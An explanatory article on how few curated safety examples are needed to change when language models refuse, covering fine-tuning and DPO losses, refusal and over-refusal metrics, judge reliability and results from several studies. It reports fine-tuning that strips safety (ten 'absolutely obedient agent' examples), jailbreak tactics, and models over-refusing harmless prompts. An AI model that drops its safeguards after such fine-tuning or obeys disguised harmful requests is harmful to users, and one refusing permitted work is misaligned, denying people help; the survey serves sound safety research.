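# How few curated safety examples it takes to change when a language model refuses

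## What refusal training is and how its effects are measured

A large language model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks, with or without giving a reason. Developers train a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with the responses they want it to give. These examples make up the training run's safety set. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists datasets ranging from 1,000 to 334,000 examples. Other researchers have found that a few hundred examples, sometimes fewer, can change how a model responds to most harmful requests. The strength of this evidence depends on how they measured refusal and what they meant by "few".

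### From predicting text to refusing requests

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a comparatively small dataset. In instruction tuning, that dataset pairs instructions with good responses, and the resulting model will explain, summarise and list things on request.

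Ordinary instruction data contains few requests that a model should refuse, so a model tuned on it tends to treat a request for a burglary guide like any other instruction. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which made the case for small safety sets, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B, an open Meta model with 7 billion parameters, only on Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They read its first 50 responses to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) tuned a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on 291,223 instruction examples. It then refused only about 1 to 3% of 218 harmful requests.

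The usual remedy is to add safety demonstrations, each of which pairs a harmful request with the safe response the model should learn to give. In one demonstration from Bianchi and colleagues, the request is "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The response begins "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I cannot provide information", then appeals to the law and offers help with something legal instead.

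Training on such pairs is supervised fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give the quantity that it minimises, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid s_i, u_i)$$

Here m is the number of examples, θ is the model's weights, u is the user's request, a is the target response, and s is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token adds a term to the loss. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6; after training raises that probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.1. Because the formula has no term for safety, the same procedure will teach a model to refuse the burglary guide or to write it, depending on the target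 text. Refusals are easy to learn because they tend to open with the same few words.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of single target responses. A safety preference pair contains two responses to one harmful request, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. For the burglary guide, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a list of ways to force a lock. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Success on the training pairs does not guarantee a change in behaviour. Menezes and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of refusals and harmful answers for an earlier version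 of their model. It reached near-perfect accuracy on those pairs but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. They attribute this to DPO comparing two finished texts, whereas a model writing freely has to start a refusal by itself.

Many of these experiments save memory by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains corrections to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much smaller matrices. Bianchi and colleagues trained rank-4 corrections to two of the attention matrices in each layer of LLaMA, so the number of trained parameters was a tiny fraction of the model's total.

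### The two rates and the tests behind them

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Papers often call it the attack success rate or the unsafe rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate of zero.

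Researchers usually measure over-refusal on borderline prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests in wording or topic. For example, "How do I kill weeds?" uses a violent verb to ask about gardening. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a common source of such prompts, contains 250 safe prompts written by hand, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, fictional settings and historical events. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, such as replacing "kill a Python process" with "kill a person".

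The XSTest annotators separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a response both declines and answers. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Röttger and colleagues caution that XSTest consists of short, simple English questions and that a good score does not show that a model performs well in general.

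Qi and colleagues built a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, with 30 in each of 11 categories that the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI prohibit, including malware, fraud and political campaigning. Other groups use other collections, and the same model can score very differently on each. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture that included safety demonstrations. The model answered 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful queries, and 25% of those in HarmBench, which Kim and Kim group with tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). Over-refusal also varies with the test. A Llama 3.1 model that Li and colleagues tuned on 2,400 examples refused 10.5% of the harmless prompts in one collection, 34.8% in XSTest and 51.9% in a third.

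### Who decides what counts as a refusal

A person or a program has to label each response. Qi and colleagues show how much the labeling matters. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then had five automatic judges score its responses to their benchmark.

| Judge | Basis of the decision | Responses flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | toxicity classifier | 1.8% |
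| Detoxify | toxicity classifier | 2.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | classifier for toxic or explicit content | 10.3% |
| Keyword match | absence of stock refusal phrases | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | usage policy, request and scoring guide | 91.8% |

The three classifiers detect abusive or explicit language, so they may miss a politely worded guide to writing malware. Researchers now tend to use classifiers built for safety testing, or general models given a scoring guide. Li and colleagues, for instance, used Llama Guard 4 for harmful requests when a benchmark had no classifier of its own, and DeepSeek V4 Flash for over-refusal.

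Keyword matching came close to GPT-4 in that experiment, but it can err in both directions. When GPT-4 was itself tested on XSTest, it answered a question about disposing of a dead hamster with condolences that began "I'm sorry", and the keyword rule of Röttger and colleagues counted this as a refusal. The rule Menezes and colleagues used made the opposite error. It found no refusal in 6 of 218 responses to harmful requests, but only one was a real failure when they read all six, which lowered the harmful-compliance rate from 2.8% to about 0.5%.

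A model judge can consider context, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge with 12 versions of its prompt. DeepSeek V3's measured harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across these versions, and most of the variation across the models tested came from rewording the prompt without changing its structure. Two judges with the same instructions can also disagree. In *Beyond Creed* (2026), two model judges labelled the same HarmBench responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.705 on two labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.806 for responses from a Llama model and 0.578 for those from a Qwen model, so a judge's reliability can depend on which model wrote the responses.

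A model used as a judge may also refuse its task, as when GPT-4 declined to classify 11 responses from a Mistral model because they were so harmful. Röttger and colleagues counted those responses as compliance. Dropping them would have excluded some of the worst responses from the calculation.

Automated judges are still checked against human annotation. Qi and colleagues compared their GPT-4 judge with human raters on 400 responses and found a kappa of 0.54 on a five-point harmfulness scale and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not. Kim and Kim report 0.81 for their over-refusal judge. These figures are respectable, but a judge that agrees with people in one setting can badly misstate the rate of compliance in another. When Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 without its system prompt on the 200 unsafe prompts, human annotators found no full compliance, but judging by GPT-4's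 labels, the model complied with 27%. On the safe prompts, human, keyword and GPT-4 judging all ranked the five model configurations in the same order. Differences measured by the same judge within one study are therefore more trustworthy than comparisons of rates across studies.

### Margins of error on small tests

Measured refusal rates have sampling error even if the judge classifies every response correctly. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Bianchi and colleagues measured over-refusal on 50 XSTest prompts, and their most heavily safety-tuned model over-refused on slightly more than half. With p = 0.5 and n = 50, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Using all 250 of XSTest's safe prompts would have reduced the margin to about 6 points.

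The formula fails when the observed rate is zero, because it gives a margin of zero. Under one of their system prompts, Qi and colleagues recorded a harmful-compliance rate of 0% on 330 requests for Llama 2 7B chat before any further fine-tuning. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers would be (1 − p)³³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.009, so a score of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of 0.9%, or one harmful answer in every 110 requests. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives a quick approximation of this rate. For a single category, which has only 30 requests, the corresponding rate is 9.5%, so a model can score zero overall and still have a real weakness in one kind of harm. Both calculations also assume that the prompts are a random sample of what users ask, and hand-picked prompts don't meet that assumption.

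Menezes and colleagues enlarged their tests for this reason. Their early safety test had 16 requests, so refusal rates of 93.8% and 75% differed by only three responses. With 218 requests, a measured refusal rate of 97.2% has a 95% confidence interval of 94.1% to 98.7%, calculated with the Wilson method, which still works for rates near 0% and 100%.

Training also adds some randomness, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce slightly different models. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes a size sweep, an experiment that varies the number of safety examples while keeping the training recipe fixed, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 100 or 200 preference pairs, the standard deviation of the harmful compliance rate across three seeds averaged about half a percentage point. This is small compared with the sampling error of a 50-prompt test, but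 it comes from one small model. Many experiments use only one seed, so their results can't show how much this variation matters.

### What "few" can mean

A claim that few examples were enough may refer to their number, their share of the training data or the number of passes over each one. Papers often mix these measures. Bianchi and colleagues describe their result both as 3% of the data and as a few hundred demonstrations. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 general instructions, so 500 demonstrations made up 2.4% of the mixture. Kim and Kim used only 256, about half as many, but combined them with just 1,024 general examples, so the safety examples made up 20% of the mixture, about eight times the share.

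The share of refusal examples in the training data can matter even when their number stays the same. Menezes and colleagues trained two versions of their model on the same 1,539 refusal examples, mixed with different amounts of general data. The model refused 50.0% of harmless prompts when general data made up 10.6% of the mixture, and 23.5% when it made up 48.7%. The test had only 34 prompts, and the margin of error on a difference between two samples of that size is about 22 points, so the 26.5-point gap is only slightly larger than the margin. The number of examples also depends on what is counted, since the 1,539 examples came from 465 harmful requests with several refusals written for each.

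A model trains on each example once per epoch, or pass through the dataset. Bianchi and colleagues trained for four epochs, so 500 demonstrations gave the model up to 2,000 exposures. Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs with a set of ten examples that taught a model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered 7.3% of harmful requests after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama 2 7B chat answered 54.2% after three epochs and peaked at 72.1% after five. All ten examples fitted into a single batch, so five epochs updated the model's weights only five times.

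## The case that a few hundred examples are enough

During pretraining, a language model processes crime reports, laws, safety warnings and many arguments about right and wrong. Researchers who think a small safety set is enough infer from this that the model can tell most harmful requests from harmless ones before anyone trains it to refuse. Ordinary instruction tuning then trains it to answer both. On this view, safety demonstrations only have to show the model how to respond to requests it can already recognise as harmful.

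If this is right, the model's harmfulness should drop steeply over the first few hundred safety demonstrations, then level off as more are added. It should also drop on harmful requests unlike those in the safety set. The model's other abilities should barely change, because the training adds so little new information.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style or format to use with people. Refusing would be one such format. Their model could hold a coherent conversation after training on 1,000 single exchanges, and adding 30 handwritten dialogues made it much better at this.

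Bianchi and colleagues found more direct evidence that models disapprove of harmful claims before any safety training. They took test instructions to write in support of hateful or controversial claims and reworded them as questions beginning "Do you think". Their models disagreed when asked whether violence against women is a migrants' issue, but those without enough safety training complied when told to write a reason why it is. Even the model trained on no safety demonstrations gave safe answers to the opinion questions. This isn't proof, because rejecting a claim is a different task from recognising a harmful request, and a question that opens with "Do you think" may invite a "no" whatever follows. Still, the model could already give the disapproving answer before safety training, as the argument requires.

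### The experiment behind the claim

Bianchi and colleagues built their own safety dataset because they found no suitable public one. Anthropic's Red Teaming dataset records people trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers, but the chatbot's replies are a mix of safe and unsafe ones and often contain no refusal. The researchers therefore kept only the questions and picked 2,000 at random. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a safe response to each, usually a refusal, and reviewed the responses by hand. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewrote the questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. The researchers checked some of the rewritten examples to make sure the responses still fit the instructions.

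They made seven training mixtures by adding 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety demonstrations to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, an open model from a different developer, on each mixture for up to four epochs in batches of 128 examples.

Although the 500 safety demonstrations are only 2.4% of the data, they influence nearly every update to the weights. The researchers set aside 500 random examples for validation and train on the remaining 20,000 for four passes in batches of 128, which takes 625 steps. A batch would contain about three safety demonstrations on average, and only about 4% of batches would contain none. With 100 demonstrations, about half of the batches would contain none.

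| Safety demonstrations added | Share of data | Average per batch | BoolQ (reading comprehension) | PIQA (physical common sense) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 76.9% | 79.7% | 31.2% |
| 300 | 1.5% | 1.9 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 31.8% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 3.1 | 77.1% | 79.5% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 6.1 | 77.2% | 79.3% | 30.8% |
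| 1,500 | 7.0% | 8.9 | 77.3% | 79.8% | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 11.6 | 77.1% | 79.3% | 33.0% |

The three columns on the right, for LLaMA 7B, show that general abilities held, as expected. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model, here ChatGPT, prefers the tested model's response to one from an older OpenAI model. The researchers used 300 of its prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the differences in that column mean little.

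Bianchi and colleagues found that the mean harmfulness score of a model's responses began to fall with the first 100 safety demonstrations, and they concluded that 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. They scored the responses with a small language model fine-tuned on human ratings of red-team conversations, on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4. The test prompts included 100 malicious instructions, 178 instructions to justify hateful claims and 100 harmful questions. Scores from the OpenAI moderation classifier followed the same pattern, as did the results for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B.

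The effect also extended to dangerous physical advice. One test asked the models to justify suggestions such as stuffing a potato into a car's exhaust pipe to reduce pollution. The more safety demonstrations the researchers added, the more often a model began its response with "No" or "I am sorry".

These measurements are weaker evidence than a harmful-compliance rate, because a mean score can fall while a model still gives some very harmful answers. The 500-demonstration model scored 1.22 out of 4 on the malicious instructions. The scoring model also rated good answers to ordinary instructions as harmful, apparently because it had trained only on red-team conversations. Bianchi and colleagues added 2,000 helpful conversations and trained a second scorer, which corrected this error and showed the same safety trend. Two of the researchers then compared the original model's responses with those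 of the models given 500 and 2,000 demonstrations, on 50 prompts from each test set, without knowing which model had written which. They judged the safety-tuned models' responses safer and saw no big drop in the quality of answers to ordinary instructions.

In the same comparison, when the prompts were harmless ones from XSTest, the researchers often preferred the model with no safety training because the others tended to refuse. Over-refusal rose with the number of demonstrations, reaching just over half at 2,000. This experiment therefore supports using a moderate number of demonstrations rather than a large one, at least when the safety set contains only harmful requests.

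### A result that doesn't fit so well

Bianchi and colleagues also trained models on the original red-team questions, without rewriting them as instructions. These models complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. This is some evidence against the idea that training only has to attach a refusal to a distinction the model already makes. The burglary question and the burglary instruction concern the same crime, so a model that had learned to refuse whatever it recognised as harmful should refuse both. What the model learned seems to have depended partly on how the request was phrased.

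A third version of the data, half questions and half instructions, reduced harmfulness about as well as instructions alone. It needed no additional examples, so supporters of small safety sets can reasonably argue that the problem was the choice of examples rather than their number. But a developer would then have to know in advance which forms of request to include.

The researchers list other limits. Their test prompts varied little in wording, and they had no labels for the groups that hateful prompts targeted, so they couldn't tell whether the models remained more harmful towards some groups than others. They tested direct requests, not jailbreaks, and expected skilled attackers to get past the safety training. They also didn't know whether the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given level of safety would change with model size.

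### Larger models

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly answer the question about size in *Think Before Refusal*. They fine-tuned 15 pretrained models, ranging from 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the same mix of 1,800 Alpaca instructions and 200 safety demonstrations. They chose the 200 demonstrations to cover seven kinds of harm, including violent crime, privacy violations and self-harm. They were mainly interested in adding short explanations to the refusals, but they also trained every model on a version of the data without them.

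With plain refusals, 13 of the 15 models complied with 5% or less of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 7% or less of those in a second collection of malicious requests. The three 70-billion-parameter models complied with at most 1% on XSTest. The two exceptions were the smallest models, Google Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters each, which complied with 10% and 17%. These results show no sign that larger models need more demonstrations.

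Compliance with harmful prompts was low, but the models also often refused harmless ones. They refused 11% to 36% of XSTest's safe prompts and 26% to 75% of a harder set of borderline prompts. The model that refused the fewest safe XSTest prompts also answered harmful prompts most often.

Si and colleagues did not train any model on the 1,800 general instructions alone, so their results don't show how much of the refusing came from the 200 demonstrations. Bianchi and colleagues counted 44 unsafe responses out of 50 in their own model, which suggests that most of the refusing came from the demonstrations in the case of LLaMA 7B. It is less certain how often newer pretrained models would refuse without them. The demonstrations also made up 10% of Si and colleagues' training data, about four times the share in the 500-demonstration run of the original sweep.

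### The smallest set: LIMA

The smallest set of safety examples in this literature is the 13 used by Zhou and colleagues, who were not studying safety in particular. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Thirteen of the 1,000 examples had prompts with some degree of toxicity or malice, for which the researchers wrote responses that declined in whole or in part and explained why. They selected the final model from between the fifth and tenth epochs, so training used each of these examples at most ten times.

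In a test of 30 potentially sensitive prompts, 80% of the model's responses were judged safe. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and the model responded safely to six of them. It refused to give a celebrity's address, for instance, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the malice was only implied.

Thirteen safety examples clearly did not make the model safe, and they may not have made much difference, since Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on only the other 987 examples. The model responded safely to 60% of the malicious prompts, but there were only ten of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The overall figure of 80% is higher mainly because it includes 20 sensitive but not malicious prompts, 18 of which received safe responses. LIMA is better evidence for the general hypothesis about style and format than for any particular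 number of safety demonstrations.

LIMA also tested what makes a small dataset effective. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the examples for quality raised the score by half a point, and prompts on varied topics did better than prompts that all asked how to do something. Adding more examples of the same sort did little. These tests measured helpfulness, not refusals, but later work on safety data took up the idea that quality and variety matter more than quantity.

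### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In early 2025, DeepSeek released several small ones, made by training open Qwen and Llama models on the output of its large model R1. These "distilled" models were good at mathematics but poor at refusing harmful requests. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the models' refusals with 1,000 examples.

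The researchers began with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. Removing duplicates, near-duplicates and anything close to their test prompts left 40,961. They wrote a policy with rules for responding to each of eight kinds of harm, then gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant policy to produce a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o graded every example from 0 to 10 on how safe the response was, whether it applied the right rules and how sound the reasoning was. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly dropping examples from over-represented sources and categories. If an example's source and category were both more common than average, its chance of removal was the product of their shares of the data.

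Training took five epochs, or just 40 steps at a batch size of 128. Each safety score in the table is the percentage of responses that Llama Guard judged safe, averaged over four test sets. Each reasoning score is an average over five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge.

| Distilled model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
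| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

One of the four test sets consists of jailbreak prompts, which Bianchi and colleagues left out of their experiment. The share of safe responses to these prompts rose from 50–60% before training to 85–94% after.

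The most direct evidence on whether more examples help is a comparison with SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset for reasoning models. Wang and colleagues trained two of the models on a random 1,000 SafeChain examples and then on all 40,000. The larger set raised the average safety score from 66.1% to 71.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 67.1% to 70.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one, an average gain of about four points from 40 times as much data. Training on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples produced scores about 21 points higher on average than training on the full SafeChain set.

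STAR-1 and SafeChain differ in too many ways for that last gap to show what makes a good example, but two further experiments narrow it down. When the researchers replaced their top-scoring 1,000 examples with 1,000 that GPT-4o graded 7.7 on average, the safety scores of the same two models fell to 76.0% and 83.9%. When they kept the original examples but deleted the chains of thought, the smallest model's score fell from 90.3% to 54.1%. Ordinary chat models did better without the reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.7% when trained on the answers alone and 91.4% with the reasoning included. All of these runs used 1,000 examples, so the content of the examples and how well they suited the model made a large difference on their own.

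STAR-1 supports using a small set rather than a large one, but it doesn't show that a few hundred examples are enough, because Wang and colleagues trained on no fewer than 1,000 of its examples. Their training data was also 100% safety examples, with no general instructions. Over-refusal appeared here too, with two of the tuned models averaging only 68.9% on a version of the XSTest score that gives half credit for a partial refusal. Adding harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones raised this to 78.1%, but lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

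### What a preference pair adds

All of these experiments used demonstrations. Preference pairs involve a different loss, so a result about 500 demonstrations doesn't automatically apply to 500 pairs. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which looks like this when u is the request, a⁺ the safe response and a⁻ the unsafe one:

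$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(a^+ \mid u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid u)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(a^- \mid u)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid u)}\right)\right)\right]$$

The average is over all pairs in the safety set. The reference model, p_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely training has made a response. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the loss discourages departures from the reference model.

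For the burglary guide request, both fractions start at 1, so their logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the refusal 10 times as likely and the guide one-thousandth as likely, the difference between the two logarithms becomes about 9.2, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.335.

Training on a demonstration of the refusal would make the refusal more likely, but the text of the guide would not be in the training data. A preference pair includes that text, so training directly lowers its probability throughout. Kumar and colleagues measured how far training had reduced the probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses from their test data. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, well past the point where a refusal would normally start, ordinary DPO had reduced the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token, a factor of about 27. This could matter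 when an attacker forces a model to begin with the opening words of a harmful answer.

Another weakness of the formula is that only the difference between the two terms counts. The loss would be just as low if the refusal became 10 times less likely and the guide 100,000 times less likely, so a model can satisfy every pair in the safety set without becoming any more likely to refuse. This may help explain why the DPO-trained model of Menezes and colleagues ranked its pairs almost perfectly but did not refuse.

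Preference pairs are also easier to get wrong. Kumar and colleagues started with 92,840 pairs from two widely used public datasets and had GPT-4o mini label each response as safe or unsafe. In one dataset, 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the safer of two bad answers. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. One of these was a polite refusal to give out a senator's home address, and the response preferred over it was "Sure, what's your question?" The researchers kept only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931, or 11.8% of the original.

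### Varying the number of pairs

Kumar and colleagues asked whether the order of the training pairs could make up for having fewer of them. They started with open models whose built-in refusals other developers had removed, so that nearly all of the safe behaviour would have to come from the new training. Their method, a curriculum, orders the pairs from easy to hard.

To rate a pair, they had the untrained model answer the request, then measured whether its answer was closer in meaning to the safe response or the unsafe one. Pairs were rated easier the closer the answer was to the safe response. They sorted the pairs from easiest to hardest and split them into three equal groups. Within each group, training started with the easiest pairs and added harder ones at a slowing rate, so that about 71% of the group was in use by the halfway point. The model trained on each group became the reference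 model for the next.

Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the average harmful-compliance rate was 9.9% with the curriculum, compared with 23.5% with ordinary DPO, on three benchmarks whose prompts differed from the training data. The researchers then repeated the experiment on two of the models with part of the data removed. The table weights the three benchmarks equally.

| Training | Approximate number of pairs | Llama 3 8B, harmful compliance | Qwen3 8B, harmful compliance |
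|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 8,700 | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Curriculum, 50% of pairs | 4,400 | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Curriculum, 75% of pairs | 6,600 | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Curriculum, all pairs | 8,700 | 11.4% | 4.0% |

Curriculum training on three-quarters of the pairs did better than ordinary DPO on all of them, on every benchmark and for both models. Kumar and colleagues rightly present this as a gain in data efficiency, but the comparison changes the training method as well as the amount of data. Only the curriculum rows show the effect of quantity alone. Llama gained little from using more than 50% of the pairs and nothing from using more than 75%. Qwen improved substantially with each additional quarter of the data, and with half the data it did worse than under ordinary DPO. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the main experiments, Qwen's results under ordinary DPO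 had a standard deviation of up to 10 points across three seeds, so the Qwen trend is probably real, but the differences between the Llama rows are too small to interpret.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that quality matters more than quantity. The researchers built another set of 45,175 pairs from the BeaverTails dataset, about four times as many as before, but the pairs came from only 4,617 different requests and the labels appeared noisier. Llama 3 8B trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO answered 72.2% of harmful requests, compared with 23.6% in the earlier experiment. For Qwen trained with the curriculum, doubling the data from half of the new pairs to all of them only reduced the rate from 24.4% to 23.2%.

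None of these results comes from a few hundred pairs. The smallest set in the curriculum study has about 4,400, nearly nine times the 500 demonstrations in the original claim. *When Do Model Internals Help?* does include sets of 100 and 200 pairs in its size sweep, but only on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about larger models. The evidence that a few hundred examples are enough comes from demonstrations, so a developer who plans to use DPO has much less evidence to rely on.

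The curriculum study gives a rough indication of what a small number of pairs can do for one kind of harm within a larger set. Requests about malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts, which would be about 155 pairs in the main experiments. After ordinary DPO, the three models answered 24.2% of such requests in the benchmarks. For hate, harassment and violence, which made up 27.4% of the training prompts, the rate was 7.1%. The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, because illegal activity had nearly as large a share of the training prompts as hate, harassment and violence, but a rate of 21.6%. When Kumar and colleagues used the curriculum instead, the models answered 3.8% of the malware requests, although such requests were just as scarce in the training data.

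## The case that breadth still needs more data

Failures like the one on malware requests make some researchers doubt that a few hundred examples are enough. They argue that a small safety set teaches a model to refuse plainly worded requests about common harms, but is much less effective for rare kinds of harm and for requests that hide their purpose behind a story, a claimed profession or altered text. They say it can also leave the model unable to tell harmful requests from borderline ones. In their view, a model needs many varied examples to handle all of these cases.

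Part of the case for more data is that a small random sample can miss rare kinds of request. If one kind makes up 0.1% of a corpus, a random sample of 500 examples has a 61% chance of missing it, because 0.999⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.61. With 5,000 examples the chance falls below 1%. But a developer who picks examples for variety, rather than at random, can include rare kinds of request in a set of almost any size. The case for more data combines two claims, that safety data has to be varied and that there has to be a lot of it, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

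### Meta's long tail

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, argues that broad safety coverage needs more data. It calls safety "inherently a long-tail problem" because most of the difficulty lies in a few unusual cases. Meta's annotators wrote prompts that combined a type of risk, such as crime or unqualified medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play, false premises, misspelling or a language other than English.

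To test the effect of more safety data, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model six times. Each run used the same roughly 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. Two of Meta's reward models then scored the responses for safety and helpfulness. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the very low scores, which mark the most unsafe responses, gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed about the same. In one example, the model refused a request for offensive content only after training on at least half of the safety examples.

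This evidence that size matters is weaker than it looks. The scores are averages, not harmful-compliance rates, and a thousand safety examples made up only 0.1% of Meta's training data. Meta would have needed about 22,000 to match the share of safety data in Bianchi and colleagues' 500-demonstration mixture, so the long rise in scores may partly reflect the proportion of safety data rather than the amount.

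Other remarks in *Llama 2* support the case for small sets. After collecting a few thousand safety demonstrations, Meta's researchers switched to preference comparisons because the model had already learned to write safe responses, often more detailed than the annotators' own. They also observed that models with less aggressively filtered pretraining data needed fewer safety examples, which fits the idea that a model learns to recognise harmful material during pretraining.

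Over-refusal also rose with the amount of safety data. Even with all of it, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

### Why WildJailbreak is so large

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built WildJailbreak, an open dataset of about 262,000 examples, for *WildTeaming at Scale*. They thought existing public safety data contained too few disguised requests. They found 16,854 user-written jailbreak prompts in two large logs of real chatbot conversations. These prompts used 6.3 tactics each on average and 5,688 distinct tactics in all. A sample of 500 prompts from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues averaged 1.8 tactics each and had 66 distinct ones. The smaller sample explains part of the difference in distinct tactics, but 666 prompts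 from a public jailbreak collection contained 510 distinct tactics.

The dataset has four parts. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests across 13 categories of risk and 50,050 harmless prompts that resemble them. Language models then rewrote prompts of both kinds using two to seven of the collected tactics, which gave 82,728 disguised harmful requests and 78,706 similarly disguised harmless prompts. The dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless prompts with ordinary answers.

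For its main experiment, "WildTeaming at Scale" trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions and 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 from each of the dataset's four types. It also trained models on only some of the types.

| WildJailbreak examples used | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
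| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

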